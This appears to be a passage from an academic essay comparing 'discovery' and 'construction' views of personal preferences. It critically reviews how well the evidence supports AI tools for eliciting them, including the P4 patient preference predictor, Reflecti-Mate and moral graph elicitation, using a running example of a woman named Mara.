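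The proposed predictor, called the P4, would start from material specific to her. This might include her emails, social media posts and medical records, answers she gave about imaginary treatments while she was well, or her choices in a game that made her trade one benefit against another. Developers would then *fine-tune* a large language model on this material, training it further so that its answers resemble hers. Doctors would describe her condition, and the model would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want the decision made, and how certain she would be.

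Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) told their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were still working on a prototype. Meanwhile, two of those critics, Starke and Jox, had helped build a similar predictor using other machine learning methods. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as accurate as relatives or more so.

Someone who holds the construction view can object that the woman may never have had a preference about tube feeding in this condition. Her choice might have depended on whether the doctor first discussed her chances of recovery or the burden of treatment, but the P4 would give an answer anyway. Critics have also pointed out that a language model's prediction can change with the wording of the prompt, and Earp and colleagues hope to fix this with better prompting. But if the woman's own answer would have depended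 on how she was asked, a model that always gave the same answer would misrepresent her.

Their replies to other critics contain most of an answer. First, they want to find the treatment that best fits her deeper values, even if she would have picked another. For example, doctors shouldn't rule out a drip just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. This is an easier target, since people's general values are steadier than their specific preferences. Second, they argue that relatives and advance directives face the same difficulty, so critics should compare the P4 with those alternatives rather than with certainty. Third, they suggested in 2024 that the P4 should show how uncertain its prediction is, partly because some patients are unsure what they want.

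The second reply is a good reason to use the P4 if the P4 predicts more accurately than relatives do, but it doesn't show that there was a preference to find. Earp and colleagues treat the problem as being unable to know for sure what she wanted, whereas on the construction view she may not have had a preference. Deeper values won't always settle the matter either. Ruth, choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, could value both certainty and an easy recovery without having ranked them.

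Showing uncertainty is more promising, but a prediction of "60% likely to refuse" could mean either that the model may lack evidence about a woman who had firmly made up her mind or that it may have plenty of evidence that she was torn. More data would help only in the first case.

The same ambiguity affects accuracy scores. Researchers test predictors on people who can still answer questions about imaginary illnesses. Suppose those people have settled answers to 60% of the questions and choose randomly between two treatments for the rest. Even a perfect predictor would be right only 80% of the time, because it would miss half of the random answers. A score of 70.6% could therefore come from a mediocre predictor of settled people or a good predictor of unsettled ones. Asking everyone the same questions twice would help distinguish these cases.

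Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects for a different reason. If the woman once wrote about what she would want, her family can read it, and fine-tuning would only lose when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If she never did, the model will rely on patterns in other people's writing and still sound like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find her relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment, for her family and doctors to weigh.

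The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because many weak clues can together support a conclusion that no single email states. But the search tool, which is also only a proposal, would suit both views. If she had written one thing at 20 and the opposite at 25, her family would see the conflict. They might work out which statement was more considered, or realise that she had never decided and that they were now deciding for her.

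### When choices and reasons disagree

People's explanations don't always fit their choices. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) designed software agents to deal with these mismatches, using a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants had divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their choices in writing.

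An agent ranks five values for each person twice, once from the points they give to policies and once from the reasons they write. Suppose a woman gives 60 points to large-scale energy generation in a few places and 40 to letting residents generate energy themselves. The researchers had linked the large-scale policy to cost-effectiveness and nature, and the residents' policy to all five values. Cost-effectiveness and nature therefore get 100 points each, while leadership, cooperation and self-determination get 40 each. But if she mentions only self-determination in her reasons, it comes first in the ranking based on them.

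When a person's two rankings conflict, the agent gives priority to the one based on their reasons. Liscio and colleagues take this rule from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that people treat what they value as a reason when they deliberate. The agent then picks the people whose two rankings differ most and asks each of them whether it interpreted their reasons correctly. Their corrections also train the language model used to interpret everyone else's reasons. The researchers suggest that people whose reasons were interpreted correctly could reconsider their choice or explain it further.

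To test the rankings, two evaluators read people's choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the best method, which combined choices with reasons, matched their judgment 71% of the time, compared with 27% for choices alone. That gap exaggerates the benefit of reasons, because the researchers had linked cost-effectiveness to every policy, so ranking by choices alone always put it first or joint first. The evaluators also disagreed on more than half of the comparisons they both judged.

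The evidence for the follow-up questions is weaker still, because no participant answered one. The researchers simulated the replies using labels that annotators had already given to the reasons. In the simulation, choosing whom to question by how much their rankings conflicted worked no better than choosing at random. Answering a question might still help the person who answers it, but a simulation can't test that.

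The design assumes that everyone has a complete ranking of the five values, with ties allowed. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that people may find some values incomparable and treat the complete ranking as a first step. Their rule for conflicts is doubtful even on the discovery view. The students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster ended up less happy with it, so the reasons people write down may not be the ones that motivate them. If Mara said that her career came first, the agent would check that it had understood her, but it wouldn't ask why she had turned down two transfers.

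### Forming a preference before modelling it

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, begin from the construction view. They think that people facing something new have to build specific preferences out of vaguer values, so a system should help them do this before it tries to learn what they want. Their system teaches a software agent to act on one person's idea of a value such as respect:

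1. The user sees a few contrasting examples of the agent's behaviour, and says whether each is respectful and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the user is going by and suggests others she could consider.
3. She says whether those features matter to her. If her idea of respect has changed, she goes back to the examples, and continues until she says that it is stable.
4. The system then asks her about whichever new example it is least sure of, and repeats this until its uncertainty is low enough.

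The system measures its uncertainty about an example as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". With probabilities of 95% and 5%, the uncertainty is 0.10, and with 55% and 45% it is 0.90. The user ends up with a model that judges any new behaviour as she would. The system follows the construction view until she says her idea is stable, then measures that idea much as someone who holds the discovery view would.

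Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people who judged whether an agent was picking apples respectfully in orchards it shared with others. The resulting models agreed with people's later judgments 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue and 50% for guessing. With nine people who judged dilemmas about driverless cars, the scores were 65% and 53%. The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and each person had time to return to the examples at most once. In the car study, a small conventional model did better, at 79%, but it needed 30 answers from each person instead of six.

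The participants judged the test examples after the dialogue. In interviews, several said that the system's suggestions had made them revise what they meant by respect, though one kept the original definition. The dialogue may therefore have raised the score partly by changing the judgments the researchers scored the system against. Values congruence in decision aids has the same problem. If participants had judged half of the examples before the dialogue, the researchers could have seen how much the participants' standard changed.

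### Asking about what someone has left out

Reflecti-Mate (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these systems to what Mara needs. The team tested it with 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to quit a job, move to a new city or care for a relative. Catholijn Jonker, one of the researchers, had also worked on Liscio's agents, but this time real users answered the questions.

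The user first writes down everything she can think of without help. A language model sorts her thoughts into *internal* ones about feelings and values, *external* ones about facts and other people, and *experiential* ones about the past. It then scores each kind by adding the number of thoughts to the number of sentences that elaborate on them. Suppose Mara writes that she would feel guilty about leaving her father, and spends three more sentences on why. She also mentions the salary and the journey home, without elaborating on either. Her scores are 4 for internal, 2 for external and 0 for experiential.

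The system then either broadens the conversation or deepens it. To broaden it, the system asks a prepared question about whatever she has covered least, such as what she has learned from similar experiences. To deepen it, the system might ask her to say more about the salary. It updates the scores after each reply and stops asking about subjects that get short answers. It gives no advice or opinions. She can end the conversation any time after ten turns.

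Half of the participants talked instead with a chatbot that used the same language model and had instructions to encourage broad and deep reflection, but kept no scores. Of those who used Reflecti-Mate, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the other chatbot. The two chatbots helped people elaborate about equally well. People who talked with the other chatbot used more analytical and less emotional language, so a helper can push someone towards one style of thinking without suggesting any ideas.

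Tarvirdians and colleagues also conclude that the ordinary chatbot made people more alike, partly because those who started out emotional became much less so. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers picked these people for their unusually emotional first answers, and emotional language seems to have dropped about as much among those who used Reflecti-Mate. The differences between the two randomly assigned groups are more reliable. The study didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. Ten participants said they were frustrated by the questions or had also expected advice.

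Reflecti-Mate fits the construction view because it gives people more to consider when deciding and never labels anything as their priority. Someone who holds the discovery view could use it too, since people may overlook something they already care about. But its scores measure only how much someone has written, and Mara may write little about her father because she has no doubt about how much he matters.

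### Which view moral graph elicitation assumes

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to combine many people's values into a guide for AI behaviour. The two stages of their method lean towards different views.

In the first stage, a chatbot asks each participant what they would pay attention to in answering a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when they lived by that value. It then writes a *values card*, a short list of what the participant attends to when acting on the value, and the participant edits it until they are satisfied. This stage mostly assumes the discovery view, because the cards draw on how people have already lived. Klingefjord and colleagues hope this will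 make it harder for a rousing speech to give people values they have never acted on. But they also draw on Charles Taylor, who would expect writing the card to shape the value somewhat.

In the second stage, a language model writes stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the system adds an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* shows which values people consider wiser in which situations. The researchers built a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows from the responses of 500 Americans. When participants were shown where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its place was fair.

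In this stage, people's values can change only through learning. An arrow is supposed to mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. The researchers tried to leave out cases where someone decides that "something fundamentally different is important", which include some of the changes that the construction view describes. If Mara put her father first by committing herself to him, without learning anything, the graph would have no arrow for that change. Where participants found no wiser value that reconciled a conflict, the graph contains no recommendation, which leaves some room for partly settled values.

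The stories are also a weakness, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A good test would give other participants an equally well-written story in which someone moves the opposite way. If they approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect the quality of the story. The problem matters more now than in 2024, because newer models write more persuasively than GPT-4.

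### The design choices compared

The table lists each view's recommendations for a system that helps someone like Mara. "Partly tested" means researchers have tried something close to the practice, though not necessarily on a decision like hers. "Inferred" means the advice follows from the view or from experiments on something else.

| Design choice | If she already has a priority | If she has no priority yet | If her values are partly settled | Evidence |
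|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of questions | Vary it, so that errors cancel out | Let her choose it, and tell her it may affect her answer | Vary it to find her limits, then let her lead | Partly tested: order changes answers. The remedies are mostly inferred |
| Stating inferences | State them with the evidence and ask for corrections | Offer them as possibilities to accept or refuse | State limits, but not an exact ranking | Partly tested: Blair and colleagues found that suggestions changed some people's definitions |
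| Considerations she hasn't raised | Add missing facts, after she has given her own reasons | Add them evenly for each option | Start with any that could rule an option out | Partly tested: Tarvirdians and colleagues asked about neglected topics but added no content |
| Imagining futures | Treat her reactions as evidence | Let her try out a commitment | Check each future against her limits, then let her try out the rest | Inferred |
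| Remembering past answers | Combine them to reduce error | Keep them, but let her start afresh | Remember limits and reopen the rest | Inferred |
| Inconsistent answers | Find out which one is mistaken | Ask which one she wants to stand by | Correct answers that break her limits, and let her choose among the others | Simulated by Liscio and colleagues. Otherwise inferred |
| When to stop | When different questions lead to the same answer | When she has decided and knows what she is giving up | When more questions no longer narrow the range | Inferred |
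| What to record | Her own words, with the date and how sure she was | What she decided and why, and what the helper contributed | Her limits and her decisions, kept separate | Inferred |

### Where the views conflict

A helper can often follow several columns at once. For example, it can vary the order of its questions between conversations and also tell Mara that the order may matter. It is harder to do this with memory. If she already has a priority, averaging her past answers measures it with less error. But if she doesn't, an early answer may become her priority just because the system keeps bringing it up.

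In the earlier calculation, moving became the better choice once the weight Mara put on her career passed about 0.444. Suppose her first conversation began with her father and she settled on 0.40. From the next month on, she would say 0.48 if asked without a reminder of that answer, which favours moving. But the system opens every conversation by reminding her of it, and each time she says 0.44, halfway between the two. All her answers then favour staying, and they look consistent.

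The system could avoid much of this by asking her again before showing her the old answer. That is good practice on both views, since a reminder would also make the two answers less independent, and averaging relies on their independence. On the discovery view, the system should average 0.40 and 0.48, because they are equally good evidence unless something went wrong in one of the conversations. On the construction view, Mara should instead say which one she stands by, since an average might be a weight she has never endorsed. If she had promised herself two years with her father and asked the system to hold her to it, the older answer should count for more.

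The discovery and construction views also conflict over how to treat inconsistency. If a person puts her career first on Monday and her father first on Thursday, a helper who holds the discovery view will look for the mistake. That is useful if she misunderstood a question, but otherwise it may pressure her to disown an answer she meant. A helper who holds the construction view may ask her to choose too soon and miss that she had the salary wrong on Monday. Whichever view is right, it makes sense to check the facts first and ask her to choose only if the conflict remains.

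Blair and colleagues let their system suggest features that users hadn't thought of, while Tarvirdians and colleagues told theirs not to introduce any new viewpoint. The stricter rule protects Mara's own thinking, but it would also stop the system from mentioning that her father might move with her. On the discovery view, she has overlooked this possibility, and mentioning it can only help her see which option serves her priority. On the construction view, a suggestion can also change what she comes to care about, so the helper should look equally hard for ways to make staying work. Researchers could compare the two rules by randomly assigning people to versions of the same system.

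Both of those systems let the user decide when she has finished, which suits the construction view. But people may stop too early. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 people wrote about a major decision and rated their own reflection as broader and deeper than the researchers' measure did. The rule that suits the discovery view, stopping when different questions lead to the same answer, may keep people going too long. If Mara has no priority, her answers may never agree, and a helper who kept asking might unsettle a decision she had already made. A reasonable compromise is to ask about her decision in two or three different ways. If the range of her answers has stopped narrowing, the helper can tell her that more questions probably won't settle it and that the rest is up to her.

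The system's notes affect every later conversation. "Mara values family over career" is short and easy for a program to use, but it records one evening's answer as a fact about her. A better note might include that she couldn't bear to see her father only at Christmas, that she chose to stay for two years, and that the conversation began with him. If she later lost the ability to decide for herself, a predictor like the P4 might use the note, and her doctors would need to know which parts she had been sure of and which she had only tried out.
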